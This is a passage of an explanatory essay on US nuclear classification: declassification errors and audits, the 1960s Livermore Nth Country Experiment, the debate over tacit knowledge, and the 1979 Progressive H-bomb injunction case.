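
The Energy Department must review its guides at least every five years. A government-wide review in 2012 suggests how many unneeded guides can accumulate. Agencies cancelled or consolidated 869 of the 3,103 guides they examined, and the Department was among those that cancelled unnecessary ones, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Report on Classification Guidance Reviews* (2012).

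The regulation seems to have changed little since 2018. A copy of the Department of Energy's rules, which its publisher last checked for updates in May 2025, still lists the criteria under their 2018 section number. In December 2025, Congress placed a related law, which sets rules against accidental releases from government archives, in Title 10 of the U.S. Code.

### Compilation and leaks

Each entry in a guide covers one statement, but several statements together can reveal more than each does separately. A single paint order with the quantity removed is harmless, but someone who collected every order for ten years, with dates and delivery addresses, might be able to estimate how many bombs the plant had finished. The regulation therefore provides for classification "by association or compilation", and reviewers receive training in it. The 1997 review group similarly warned that under portion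 marking, in which each paragraph has its own classification, the reviewer must still check the paragraphs as a whole.

Judging compilation is harder than looking up an entry in a guide, because the reviewer sees one document and cannot know what other information a reader already has. An official who took compilation seriously enough could justify withholding almost anything, since any fact might be the one a reader lacks. The rule works best for a collection that the government itself is about to publish, because the reviewer can at least see everything in it.

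Under Part 1045, an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify the leaked information. If the disclosure is sufficiently "authoritative or credible", a senior official considers whether to declassify the information. A similar rule applies to ordinary secrets. *Declassifying Classified Information* reports a court ruling that classified information stays classified until the government officially discloses it. Quist also mentions a complaint that officials are sometimes slow to recognize when a secret is lost.

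The rule can be useful when published information is unconfirmed, even if it looks absurd for officials to guard something anyone can buy at a newsstand. A claim in one magazine may be wrong, and a foreign engineer who relied on it could waste a year. Secrecy serves no further purpose once a fact is in every textbook. The 1997 review group thought leaked information should stay classified if declassifying it would remove significant doubts for even some potential adversaries.

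### Why officials do not comment

The same reasoning explains the Department of Energy's "no comment" policy. According to *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014), comment from a person with a clearance can do more damage than the original publication, because it can confirm where the information is, that it is classified, or that it is accurate. For example, an official who confirms one of ten incompatible published accounts of a device also rules out the other nine.

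A "comment" is therefore anything that would help an uncleared person find the information or confirm its status or accuracy. Reading an unmarked article or keeping a copy is not a comment, but writing "this is classified" in the margin is, and the article then needs to be reviewed and protected as a classified document. An employee may collect public articles about nuclear weapons in general, but may not collect only those that contain secrets. Such a collection would be a pure case of compilation, because every article in it would be public and the secret would lie only in which articles were chosen.

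Declining to comment can also reveal classified information. If a reporter asks an engineer about five claims in a magazine, and the engineer denies four and declines to comment on the fifth, the reporter has a good idea which one is true. The bulletin therefore suggests that employees decline to discuss whole subjects, with a reply such as "We do not comment on this type of information." It similarly advises against cleaning a computer on which someone has only read a classified document online, because the cleaning could draw attention to the document.

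The policy of official silence has drawbacks. Correcting a false and alarming story about weapons would help readers judge the next one, so officials generally don't comment, although the Department can make exceptions for reasons such as safety and public health. An author who submits a manuscript for review can learn the result, but nobody else may. Silence is most effective while the public record is confused, because it adds very little doubt once several independent sources agree on a fact.

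### The releases of the 1970s

All these rules depend on reviewers applying them to every page. The first large test, the government's declassification of nearly 1.5 million old documents from 1971 to 1976, went badly. In May 1979, while the government was in court against *The Progressive*, a visitor found a very sensitive weapon document in the public section of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. The discovery weakened the government's case.

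Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported in *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979) that the document had been available since July 1975, by request or on the library's public shelves, and that the library had no record of how many people had read or copied it. An expert involved in the review testified that the document's release was the most serious breach of security since the Second World War. The auditors also thought the Department had not tried very hard to get it back quickly.

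GAO's *DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Design Documents* (1979) blames the errors on the way the Department of Energy had organized the work. Managers had taken many shortcuts to speed it up. No single group had seen the review of a document through to the end. Some reviewers were not trained in classification, and others did not understand the technical subject of the reports. There were also clerical mistakes. The report concludes that the Department should have predicted errors, given so much pressure to declassify quickly.

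In one group of documents that the Department rechecked, reviewers had wrongly released about 6 percent. GAO's figure describes only that group, so it does not support an estimate of 90,000 mistaken releases among all 1.5 million documents. People usually recheck the files they are already worried about, and the full set probably included many documents on subjects where a mistake was unlikely.

### The page audits from 1999

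The next wave of errors came mostly from other agencies. In 1995 President Clinton ordered the declassification of historically valuable records at least 25 years old. The order covered National Security Information, which, unlike Restricted Data, can lose its protection automatically with age. The State Department and the armed services had nuclear papers scattered through their files, and they released some of these papers by mistake when they opened the files.

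Congress responded in 1998 by requiring agencies to check such records page by page, unless the records were highly unlikely to contain Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data. It also told the Energy Department to report on data that had already been released inadvertently. The department's first report was the *Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999). Auditors had examined about 948,000 pages and found documents containing such data that totaled about 14,890 pages, or 1.6 percent.

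Later reports gave very different figures. The table covers the reports with available counts. "Restricted pages" are pages that contain either kind of data.

| Report | Pages examined | Total length of documents found | Restricted pages in them | Restricted pages per million examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, August 1999 | 948,000 | 14,890 pages | Not given | Not given |
| Second, December 1999 | About 52 million | About 560 pages | About 40 | Under 1 |
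| Seventh, May 2002 | About 2 million | Not given | 94 | 47 |
| Twelfth, August 2003 | 1.28 million | 4,886 pages | 574 | About 450 |
| Nineteenth, November 2005 | Over 150,000 | Not given | 115 | Up to 770 |
| Twenty-first, May 2006 | 2.59 million | Not given | 9 | 3 or 4 |

The second row comes from the Department of Energy's *Second Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999) and the fifth from the Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Nuclear Info* (2006). The Department of Energy gave Congress the 2002, 2003 and 2006 figures. The last column, calculated by division, goes up and down and varies by a factor of about a thousand, so it cannot show reviewers steadily improving or getting worse.

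Part of the difference comes from what the auditors counted. The 14,890 pages in the first report are the full length of the documents, including pages with nothing secret on them. The second report gives both the full length and the number of restricted pages, and only about one page in fourteen was restricted. In 2003 it was about one in eight. If the documents in the first report were similar, perhaps one or two thousand of their pages were restricted. The 574 pages reported for 2003 include only restricted pages, so they are not comparable with the 14,890. Measured by the length of the documents, the 2003 figure is about 0.4 percent, a quarter of the first report's.

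The choice of files matters even more. The first report covered only files with known problems, four series and one collection of four more, and it brought together all the cases then known, including some reported by other agencies. The second audit covered publicly available records in the National Archives, most of them unrelated to nuclear weapons. Restricted pages also tend to cluster. In 2003, 338 of the 489 documents came from a single series. The 2006 audit covered microfilm.

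The auditors cannot have read everything with equal care either. The Department of Energy (1999) told Congress that it had begun the year with 15 reviewers at the National Archives and had since increased the number to 44. Each of the 44 would have to cover nearly 5,000 pages every working day to get through 52 million pages in a year, about 25 times the speed that the National Research Council was told to expect of an experienced reviewer. They must have skimmed or sampled much of the material, or ruled out whole boxes as unlikely to contain anything restricted. That was a sensible use of their time, but the second audit may also have missed some restricted pages as a result.

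GAO's 6 percent is even harder to compare with these figures, because it is a share of documents, not pages, and comes from a review of old classified documents in the Department's own program, where weapon information was much more common than in State Department files. Reviewers of weapons documents could easily release more secrets by mistake than reviewers of old embassy correspondence, even if they were more careful.

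The audits count the restricted pages that the original reviewers missed, as a share of everything released, but not the ones they caught. The 2003 report comes closest to a fair comparison. The Department had checked 813,000 newly declassified pages and found 45 documents with restricted data, against 489 in the 1.28 million older pages. The rate for the newer pages was about one-seventh as high, which the Department credited to its training of nearly 2,000 people from other agencies. The training may well have helped, but the two sets of pages came from different files, so part of the improvement could be luck.

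### What went wrong, and how much it mattered

The causes are easier to compare than the rates. In 2003, 470 of the 489 documents had faulty markings. Some papers that contained Restricted Data had only the stamp for ordinary secrets, so they looked eligible for automatic release. In other cases reviewers missed correct markings. The first report found correctly marked papers in most of the problem files. Most of these errors, then, were not failures to judge where general physics ends and weapon design begins, because reviewers who overlook a stamp or have never learned what it means don't consider that question.

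Difficult judgments also go wrong, though there is less evidence about how often. The National Research Council heard that different officials applying the same guidance could reach "startlingly different conclusions" about a document. It called this evidence anecdotal and cited Glenn Seaborg, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Nobody seems to have measured this disagreement by giving the same documents to several reviewers.

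The damage from the archive releases is uncertain. The first report mentions only one case with compelling evidence that a researcher had obtained and used the information, which was not about weapon design. The Department argued that old designs are still dangerous because they are simpler, and that official papers are more valuable to a foreign program than rumors. In Saldarini's *Nuclear secrets mistakenly declassified*, Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists disagreed. He thought the releases mattered little for proliferation and pointed out that a foreign government would have to wonder whether an official document was a deliberate deception. That argument seems weak for a page lost in a routine file, which would be an unlikely place to plant false information. He argued more convincingly that agencies could go on declassifying, because the auditors had found and withdrawn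 the papers and had stopped about 22,500 more pages before release.

The audits also don't count the opposite error, in which a reviewer withholds something harmless. Auditors can find mistaken releases by checking public shelves, but few people search the locked files for documents that didn't need to be secret. If the Department is judged only by its mistaken releases, it has an incentive to withhold more.

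In 1995, the National Research Council suggested that the Energy Department test faster methods, including artificial intelligence that would sort documents by how likely they were to contain Restricted Data. It first wanted an experiment in which the new method would pick out documents that seemed safe to release and two human reviewers would check them, to measure the error rate before any were released. The Council noted that no such data existed even for the process then in use. The U.S. Code's *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data* now requires the government's plan for checking archives to state how far agencies will use automated declassification technology. It also requires the Energy Department to report any accidental releases to Congress every two years.

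## Two tests of what uncleared physicists could design

Careful review protects what the government has written down, but it doesn't stop physicists from working out a weapon design for themselves. In 1964 a government laboratory set out to test whether they could, and in 1976 a Princeton undergraduate tried something similar on his own.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, was the younger of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons. Most of what the public knows about its experiment comes from heavily redacted reports collected by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington. Intelligence analysts had once asked which country would be the fourth to get the bomb. After France became the fourth in 1960, they began to worry about an unknown "Nth country" instead. In 1963 President Kennedy warned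 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

The laboratory wanted to know whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons", could produce a credible design from unclassified information alone, according to a declassified passage in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. The rules required a weapon with a "militarily significant" explosive force, without specifying a figure. A few such weapons were supposed to give a small nation real influence abroad.

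Livermore began the project with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year for a regular job at the laboratory. The physicists could read anything in the open literature and get unclassified help with computing and other technical work.

All three held security clearances, which they needed because any weapon design they produced would be born secret. They counted as outsiders for the test only because the rules required them to avoid all classified information.

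An informal committee oversaw the project, and the physicists could communicate with it only in writing. James Frank, the experienced weapon designer who edited the final report, explained that a raised eyebrow or a surprised expression could have revealed information.

The work took about three years instead of the one the managers had expected, though the physicists put in only about three person-years in total. They finished a draft report in December 1966 and submitted their design to a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Nobody built the device. Dobson and Selden then spent months presenting the project to officials at the CIA, the State Department and elsewhere, in the style of a television news program. Dobson later recalled that Frank didn't tell them until after their last briefing at Livermore that the bomb would have worked, with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

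### What the judges could not conclude

The verdict was an expert opinion about a design on paper, and although Frank and his colleagues were well placed to give one, Livermore's own history was a reason for caution. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, the laboratory's designers had all of Los Alamos's written knowledge when it opened in 1952, yet their first two test devices failed. But the designers were deliberately trying something new, so their failures do not show that a more cautious design would also have failed.

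The judges also could not say that any three physicists would have done as well. When asked about this at a briefing, Frank suggested that not just any three would have. The laboratory was selective in hiring physicists and even more selective in hiring postdoctoral researchers, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. A small country might have had a few people as good, but in 1964 it probably would not have had computers like Livermore's.

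It is also unclear how well the laboratory kept its secrets from the experimenters. Their report has an appendix on what they knew about weapons beforehand and on possible security leaks, both at the laboratory and in print, but the Energy Department has withheld its substance. If the physicists picked up a useful hint at the laboratory, the experiment made the task look easier than it was.

Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, pointed out that scientists may choose what interests them, while a government may mostly want quick results. A real program might therefore have gone faster than the experiment, or slower because of quarrels over money and staff that the three postdocs never faced. With only one team, the laboratory could not estimate how often such an effort would succeed. The postdocs thought their fission design was credible without a test but saw no way to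 say the same of a hydrogen bomb.

Frank told his audiences that the only unclassified facts about the experiment were that the physicists had used open sources and that they had succeeded. The government has since released more, but it still withholds the report's main conclusions and its entire bibliography. Each work in the bibliography was open to the public, so the Department is presumably treating the list as a compilation. The National Security Archive has appealed some of the cuts, arguing that the Department may have withheld facts from one report that it had already released in another. The Archive does not object to protecting design information as such.

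### The Princeton paper

Ted Taylor, a former weapon designer, had been arguing that the only real obstacle to building a crude bomb was getting the material. John Aristotle Phillips, a physics student who called himself below average, wanted to make a political point by designing one on paper. If he could do it, he reasoned, almost any intelligent person could, and the government would have to guard plutonium better. The physicist Freeman Dyson agreed to advise him but said he would provide no classified information. Phillips handed in the paper in May 1976 and got an A.

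The paper is weaker evidence than the Livermore report, although Dyson's student was more ordinary than the unusually able people in Livermore's test. Livermore's judges had a detailed design to assess, but Dyson later wrote that his student's sketch of the bomb was too rough for anyone to ask meaningfully whether it would explode. He was frightened by how quickly a twenty-year-old had collected the information. The project also lacked Livermore's written-only rule, so a student who was good at reading faces might have learned something from his adviser without either of them intending it.

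Many accounts add that the government classified the paper. Zhang and Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified it and made it illegal to distribute, but they name no agency or order. TIME also reported that the paper "had to be classified", and that Pakistani agents tried to kidnap its author. *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, Lange's less dramatic account in the Princeton alumni magazine, describes French and Pakistani callers who asked for a copy and were politely refused. It doesn't mention classification. Phillips reported the Pakistani approach to the FBI.

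The claim that the government seized the paper is probably wrong. Dyson took it out of circulation himself, which may be how the story began. Phillips and Dyson both talked to the press, and Phillips published a book about the affair in 1979.

The story could be true in one sense, since a workable design would have been born secret. It is hard to say whether this sketch qualified. Even if it did, the Act's main criminal provision would have covered its distribution only if Phillips met the test of hostile intent or "reason to believe".

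### Whether the line had failed

The Livermore result suggests that the rules separating open physics from secret weapon design had already failed. Officials had released facts one at a time, and trained readers combined them with their own calculations to work out what the rules were supposed to protect. This took about three person-years, well below the fifteen allowed by the Smyth Report's college-laboratory test. Classifying their report could not stop physicists in another country from doing the same work.

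Others hold that a paper design is still a long way from a weapon. An appendix to the Livermore report estimated the cost of a small program and found that the major expense was the nuclear material. The plants to produce it would cost around $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, including pay for several hundred people. The country would also need factories and workshops to make everything else, which these figures don't cover. In 1979 the judge in the *Progressive* case made a similar remark about the industrial capability that a hydrogen bomb requires.

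Both views can be right. By 1967 governments could no longer rely on secrecy to keep a basic fission design from very able physicists, but having such a design did not give anyone a bomb. It is harder to determine whether the remaining obstacle is mostly material or mostly skill. Governments can guard material, but a program can develop skill through practice or hire people who already have it.

### The case for tacit knowledge

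The best-known argument for the importance of skill comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can pass on in a document as words or symbols, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can. Their newspaper version of the argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, compares tacit knowledge to knowing how to ride a bicycle. Most people can ride one, but few could explain how, and nobody teaches a child with a list of instructions.

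Their evidence is mainly historical. In 1943 some leading physicists thought that designing the bomb would be easy once the material was available. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to bother joining Los Alamos. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

Countries that copied the bomb also had trouble. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description in June 1945. Soviet scientists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but they still needed four years to reproduce the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The British also took longer than the Americans, although some of their scientists had worked on the American project.

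The sociologists also interviewed American weapon designers, who insisted that their enormous computer programs could not replace human judgment. Only a few dozen people in the country were fully experienced designers. Dennis reports that the laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapon designer.

MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that the bomb could in an important sense be "uninvented". If designers stopped working and trained no successors, a later generation would have to repeat something like the original invention, even with all the documents. Frank had told audiences in the 1960s that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find it much harder to transfer the understanding behind them.

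### Objections to the argument

The Soviet delay may also have come from the difficulty of producing plutonium, which Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge took a massive effort in a country ruined by war. If the designers were ready before the plutonium was, their lack of experience may not have delayed the bomb at all. The four years show only that a good description was not enough, not how much of the time went into learning skills.

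Dennis has a better example in Pakistan, which reportedly received a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons from China in 1982. The gift seems to have made little difference to how fast Pakistan developed its own bomb. This example comes closer to separating the effect of skill from that of material, since Pakistan already had the material if the reports are right, but the evidence is press coverage of a secret program.

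The Livermore experiment is the nearest thing to a test of the argument, and its result counts somewhat against it. Beginners with no hands-on experience produced a design that veterans thought would work. Judgment built up over ten years may matter a great deal for a light, efficient and reliable warhead but much less for a crude one. The sociologists partly accept this. They say their research does not rule out someone building a crude device fairly quickly by taking short cuts, as they say South Africa had to some extent done. Their argument remains strongest for the skills needed to make the parts, which the experiment did not test.

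The interviews are also open to doubt. Weapon designers had reason to say that nobody could replace them, particularly in the 1990s, when the Cold War had ended and they worried about their jobs and a ban on testing. They may still have been right, but outsiders cannot check, because the designers say they cannot describe their skill.

Finally, tacit knowledge can spread. Governments can hire people who have it, as Dennis believes Iran did with a former Soviet weapons scientist, and manufacturers can build it into equipment. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge causes more early failures, higher costs and longer delays but is unlikely to stop a determined program. That seems about right. The Energy Department's own reviewers in the 1990s expected much the same of secrecy, that it would delay proliferation but not prevent it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*,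 treats tacit knowledge as one part of a larger system that also includes materials and institutions, and argues that lasting disarmament requires dismantling the whole system.

### Fissile material as the bottleneck

Fissile material is much easier to control than information, which is easy to copy and impossible to take back. Plutonium and enriched uranium come from large, expensive plants, and inspectors can count what the plants produce. A country that tries to make them secretly is also likely to attract attention. South Africa's program was small and covert, but Mackenzie and Spinardi say that American intelligence followed it in reasonable detail. Wilson notes that Oppenheimer had argued after the war for a system that focused more on materials than on documents.

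Because a bomb requires both material and a design, one strong barrier can make up for a weak one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that secrecy stops half of the groups that want a bomb, that control of material stops 99 in 100, and that the two work independently. One group in 200 then succeeds. Without any secrecy, one in 100 would succeed, which is worse but not a catastrophe, whereas half would succeed without control of material.

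A government that can afford to produce plutonium can also afford good physicists, so secrecy about basic design adds the least protection against the richest programs. It matters more against a group that has stolen its material, because design and skill are then the only obstacles left. Long after the experiment, Selden worried that a terrorist group could build a weapon if it had real technical ability and a lot of resources. Taylor's claim that material is the only real obstacle goes too far, because secrecy still provides some protection if material is stolen.

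### Fields without a bottleneck

Other dangerous technologies may not require a material as hard to obtain as plutonium. In the invented example, removing the material barrier leaves only secrecy, which stops half. Prevention then depends mostly on controlling information, although facts are no easier to keep secret than before. Keeping them secret may even be harder if many people use the same knowledge for ordinary work and would object to losing it.

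Tacit knowledge may provide a second barrier in such fields, but perhaps not for long. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Companies then standardized the method and sold machines for it, and today a user needs only to learn the machine. Dangerous procedures could become easier in the same way without anyone publishing a secret, so a rule that was safe when a technique took years to learn might become unsafe once a company sells the technique as a kit.

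In computer security, the description may itself be the weapon. A program that breaks into other computers is information, and anyone with a working copy can run it. The comparison with a bomb design on paper fails because the attacker doesn't need to build a factory.

Zhang and Henderson suggest that if AI systems can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps rely less on restricting information and more on "downstream interventions". This is good advice for nuclear weapons, because the downstream controls already exist and protect something scarce. In another field, someone would first have to find a step that is similarly hard to hide and hard to do without, which might involve a particular material, machine or service. Where there is no such step, the Livermore result is more worrying, because a few able people with a library could get most of the way to a weapon.

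## United States v. Progressive, 1979

The Livermore physicists gave their design to the government, and Dyson took the Princeton student's paper out of circulation himself, so neither case tested whether officials could stop a private person from publishing. Officials had to find out in 1979, when Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with an undergraduate degree in economics, wanted to explain the hydrogen bomb in *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Madison, Wisconsin.

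### The article and the restraining order

*From classified to commonplace* (Wellerstein, 2008) traces Morland's project to Herbert York's 1976 history of the hydrogen bomb. York, a former head of the Livermore laboratory, argued that secrecy had prevented a real debate about the weapon, but he also told readers that he was leaving out one central technical fact that was still secret. Morland thought this undermined York's argument. He believed that official secrecy led citizens to leave nuclear weapons to the experts. He spent two years reading public sources, talking to former laboratory employees and trying out ideas on physicists who had no classified information.

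On February 27, 1979, the magazine sent the finished article to the Energy Department. According to Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), managing editor Samuel Day asked the Department to verify the article's technical accuracy. The Department could hardly do so, because it tries never to confirm secrets.

John Griffin, the director of classification, and Duane Sewell, an assistant secretary, decided that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. On March 2 Sewell met the editors and told them the Department wanted to stop only the restricted portions. He offered to help rewrite them so that the article could appear. *The H-Bomb Case* quotes the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, as "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's limited background could so easily have found what officials were calling perhaps the country's most important secret.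 On March 7 the magazine's lawyer told the Department that the magazine would publish the article unless a court stopped it.

The government sued on March 8. The judge in Madison disqualified himself, and on March 9 Warren, who sat in Milwaukee, issued a temporary restraining order. Knoll complained in *Wrestling with Leviathan* (1979) that Warren had issued the order without reading the manuscript.

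By the full hearing on March 26, Warren had read many affidavits and was ready to issue an injunction. But first he gave the two sides a last chance to settle, an idea he took from a brief by the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation had urged the magazine to consider the damage the article could do to both arms control and press freedom. It expected similar conflicts over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. Such research might someday reveal means of destruction that nobody ought to publish, while also raising policy questions that the public badly needed to discuss. The Federation thought negotiation would serve both interests better than a court fight.

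Warren proposed a panel of two senior weapons scientists, two media representatives, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. The panel would have ten days to discuss specific deletions. He gave the parties until two o'clock that afternoon to accept. They did not both agree, so he issued a preliminary injunction to last until a full trial. *U.S. v. The Progressive* quotes the injunction as covering any information in the article "designated by the Secretary of Energy as Restricted Data". The government, a party to the case, could therefore decide how much of the article the magazine had to withhold.

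### Public facts in a new combination

The defense said that Morland had only assembled facts that any diligent person could find, and that other countries either had them already or could get them. The government replied that the article contained a core of information that nobody had ever published. It also argued that even public facts could become secret when "drawn together, synthesized and collated" in a way that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

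The argument about synthesis went much further. Reviewers already considered compilation when deciding what to release from the government's own files, but the government now wanted to apply the same idea to what a private citizen had learned by reading.

James Goodale, a lawyer and executive vice president of the New York Times Company, objected that every invention is a combination of public facts. In *'Born Classified'* (1979) he argued that the government was in effect claiming any new idea about atomic weapons as soon as somebody had it. The government did not really deny this. In a brief that Goodale quotes, it explained that Restricted Data in the article would be secret even if it was Morland's own original work.

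Goodale showed how broadly the argument would apply, but a combination of facts can still be more useful than the separate facts. Warren pointed out that an author has to recognize which facts are relevant, ask the right questions and make good guesses. He mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the force of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Very few of the magazine's other readers could have done the calculation.

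*The United States vs. The Progressive* (1979), a selection of affidavits that the magazine printed in May, includes testimony from government witnesses that earlier publications mixed correct hints with incorrect ones, and that many very different designs were possible. If so, Morland's main contribution was to tell readers which hints to believe.

Witnesses for the defense thought the selection was easy. One said that a physicist could reach Morland's conclusions within hours, and another that an intelligent reporter could probably do it. But one of them conceded that Morland might have gathered public information in a way nobody had before, although the witness did not find this obvious. There was also a warning that the government's experts, who worked with classified information every day, might find it hard to judge what an outsider could deduce.

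Nobody properly tested whether what Morland had written could be derived from published sources alone. Theodore Postol, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, came closest, with two affidavits that argued from published references. One of his sources was an article by Hans Bethe, a leading witness for the government. The government had Postol's second affidavit placed in the court's secret file. But Postol already knew what Morland had written, which made it much easier to reach the same answer from published sources.

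Five other physicists who supported the defense had the opposite problem because they could not legally read the article. Two had refused security clearances on principle, and the Justice Department had refused to clear the other three before the hearing. They could say what a physicist might work out, but not whether it matched what Morland had written. Livermore had avoided both problems in its experiment by keeping its physicists away from the answer and letting experienced designers judge the result. Warren considered appointing a panel of experts, but he thought it would only add more conflicting opinions. A small version of the Livermore experiment would have been more informative, but Warren could hardly have waited for it because his restraining order was about to expire.

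### Judge Warren's reasoning

American courts start with a strong presumption against prior restraint. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court left a narrow exception for cases such as publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a leaked government history of the Vietnam War, and lost six to three.

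The justices in the majority in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971) did not agree on a single test. Justice Stewart asked whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Justice Brennan was stricter and, according to the summary in Sacramento State's *New York Times v. US*, required that publication "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea.

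Warren did not think Morland had written a "do-it yourself" guide, since a country would need a large, sophisticated industry and gifted scientists to build a hydrogen bomb. But he thought the article might give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys" and so help it get the weapon sooner. To show how long a simple oversight can last, he said that French physicists in the late 1930s had failed to take full account of how neutrons multiply in a chain reaction, and that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He also noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some twenty-six years after the first American test, which he took as a sign that the information was not so easy to find. Even if other countries would eventually build the bomb, he thought a delay could be very important, as it had been when Hitler's V-weapons came too late to change the war.

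This is the best part of the opinion because it addresses what the article would save a foreign program, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The French example shows that good physicists can miss an idea for a year, but it doesn't show that they would still miss it after twenty-six. Most countries without a hydrogen bomb also had no fission bomb, so they could not have used the secret. Of the countries known to have set off a nuclear explosion by 1979, only India had no hydrogen bomb.

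Saving a country time also does not easily satisfy Stewart's test. Warren found that the article "could materially reduce" the time some countries needed, and a few paragraphs later that publication "will result" in direct and immediate damage. He gave no new evidence for the change from "could" to "will". He compared the article to news of troop movements, reasoning that a nuclear war might now begin without warning. But a country that learned something from *The Progressive* would still have needed years to turn it into a weapon.

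Warren then compared the consequences of a mistake. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, though that error could later be corrected. If he wrongly ruled against the government, he might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

That is a good reason for caution when experts disagree, but Warren left out probability. He needed to estimate how much this article added to the risk, given that a foreign government might learn the same things elsewhere, and he never tried. Without that estimate, his argument would justify suppressing almost anything connected with hydrogen bombs. Lawyers for the *New York Times* had anticipated the problem in a 1971 brief that Goodale quotes. They said that disaster had to be nearly certain and the chain of causation direct, because anything less risked "having the exception swallow up the rule".

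Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers in three ways:

- **They were history.** The events had taken place three to twenty years earlier. This is a fair distinction, although age has little to do with it. The central idea of the hydrogen bomb dated from 1951 and was twenty-eight years old by 1979, but it had not gone out of date.
- **The government had shown no real danger.** Warren wrote that officials had given no cogent reason for secrecy apart from possible embarrassment. He exaggerated. Stewart's opinion accepts that the executive was right about some of the documents. Stewart voted against the injunction because he could not say that damage would surely follow.
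- **No statute had authorized an injunction.** In 1979 the government had the Atomic Energy Act, and Warren considered this the most important difference.

Goodale doubted that the Atomic Energy Act applied, because it punishes anyone who "communicates" Restricted Data but does not mention publishing. In the Pentagon Papers case, a district judge had ruled that very similar words in the Espionage Act did not cover newspapers, partly because Congress had used "publish" in other sections of that law. Warren held, without discussing this history, that the Atomic Energy Act's wording covers publishing in a magazine. He added that he would have been justified in issuing the injunction even without a statute.

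Warren also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear weapons. Knoll answered that the article was about secrecy, and that printing the supposed secret would demonstrate how ineffective the secrecy system was. The deletions that Warren thought harmless would have removed the evidence for the magazine's main claim. Still, very few readers could have told a correct explanation from a wrong one, so the article alone could not have proved much to them.

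### Bethe and Kidder

Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate at Cornell, had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war. In his affidavit he swore that the article's concepts were not in the public literature and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programs knew them. Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at Livermore who testified for the defense, thought Bethe had signed without seeing all the relevant information and proposed that they debate the matter privately. *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence* (Morland, 2002) contains their ten letters, published after Kidder persuaded the government to declassify the secret ones. Cornell had no facility for classified mail, so Bethe had to read the secret letters at government offices while traveling.

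Kidder relied on publications from a neighboring field of civilian research. In 1976 a visiting Soviet physicist had spoken freely to American audiences about a subject that was classified under American rules. Officials in Washington then telephoned the laboratories and urged them to keep the talk quiet, and a magazine reported the calls. In November 1977 Livermore's classification officer warned Griffin in a letter that scientists in several countries seemed to know the classified idea, and that one of them had said he knew it was classified. The officer expected public discussion within a few years and asked whether silence still had any real advantage. Sixteen months later, Griffin ruled that Morland's article contained Restricted Data.

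Bethe considered each published item separately and found little harm in any of them. One described an idea without connecting it to weapons, and another made that connection rather vaguely without describing the idea. He thought a foreigner would have to be "very astute" to put the two together, and added that the most creative scientists do not usually read very much.

Kidder asked him to consider who would be reading the articles. If the secret was as vital as three cabinet secretaries had sworn, Kidder wrote, foreign governments would not search for it amateurishly. A government that seriously wanted a hydrogen bomb would have a group of competent physicists search the literature systematically. Kidder thought such a group was certain to find the articles and to understand them once it had them together.

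Bethe agreed with Kidder that they differed over whether to judge the articles separately or together. He accepted that some governments would probably set up such groups, but he worried about governments that had not yet decided that they wanted a hydrogen bomb and might be tempted by an easy route. West Germany and Japan could probably discover the principle but had chosen not to build nuclear weapons. South Africa and Argentina had competent scientists who might not be quite good enough to find it by themselves. Bethe called the earlier disclosures a "slow leak" and the article a "blow-out". He doubted that foreign spies could repeat Morland's work, because Morland had visited sensitive installations that would never have admitted a South African or an Argentine.

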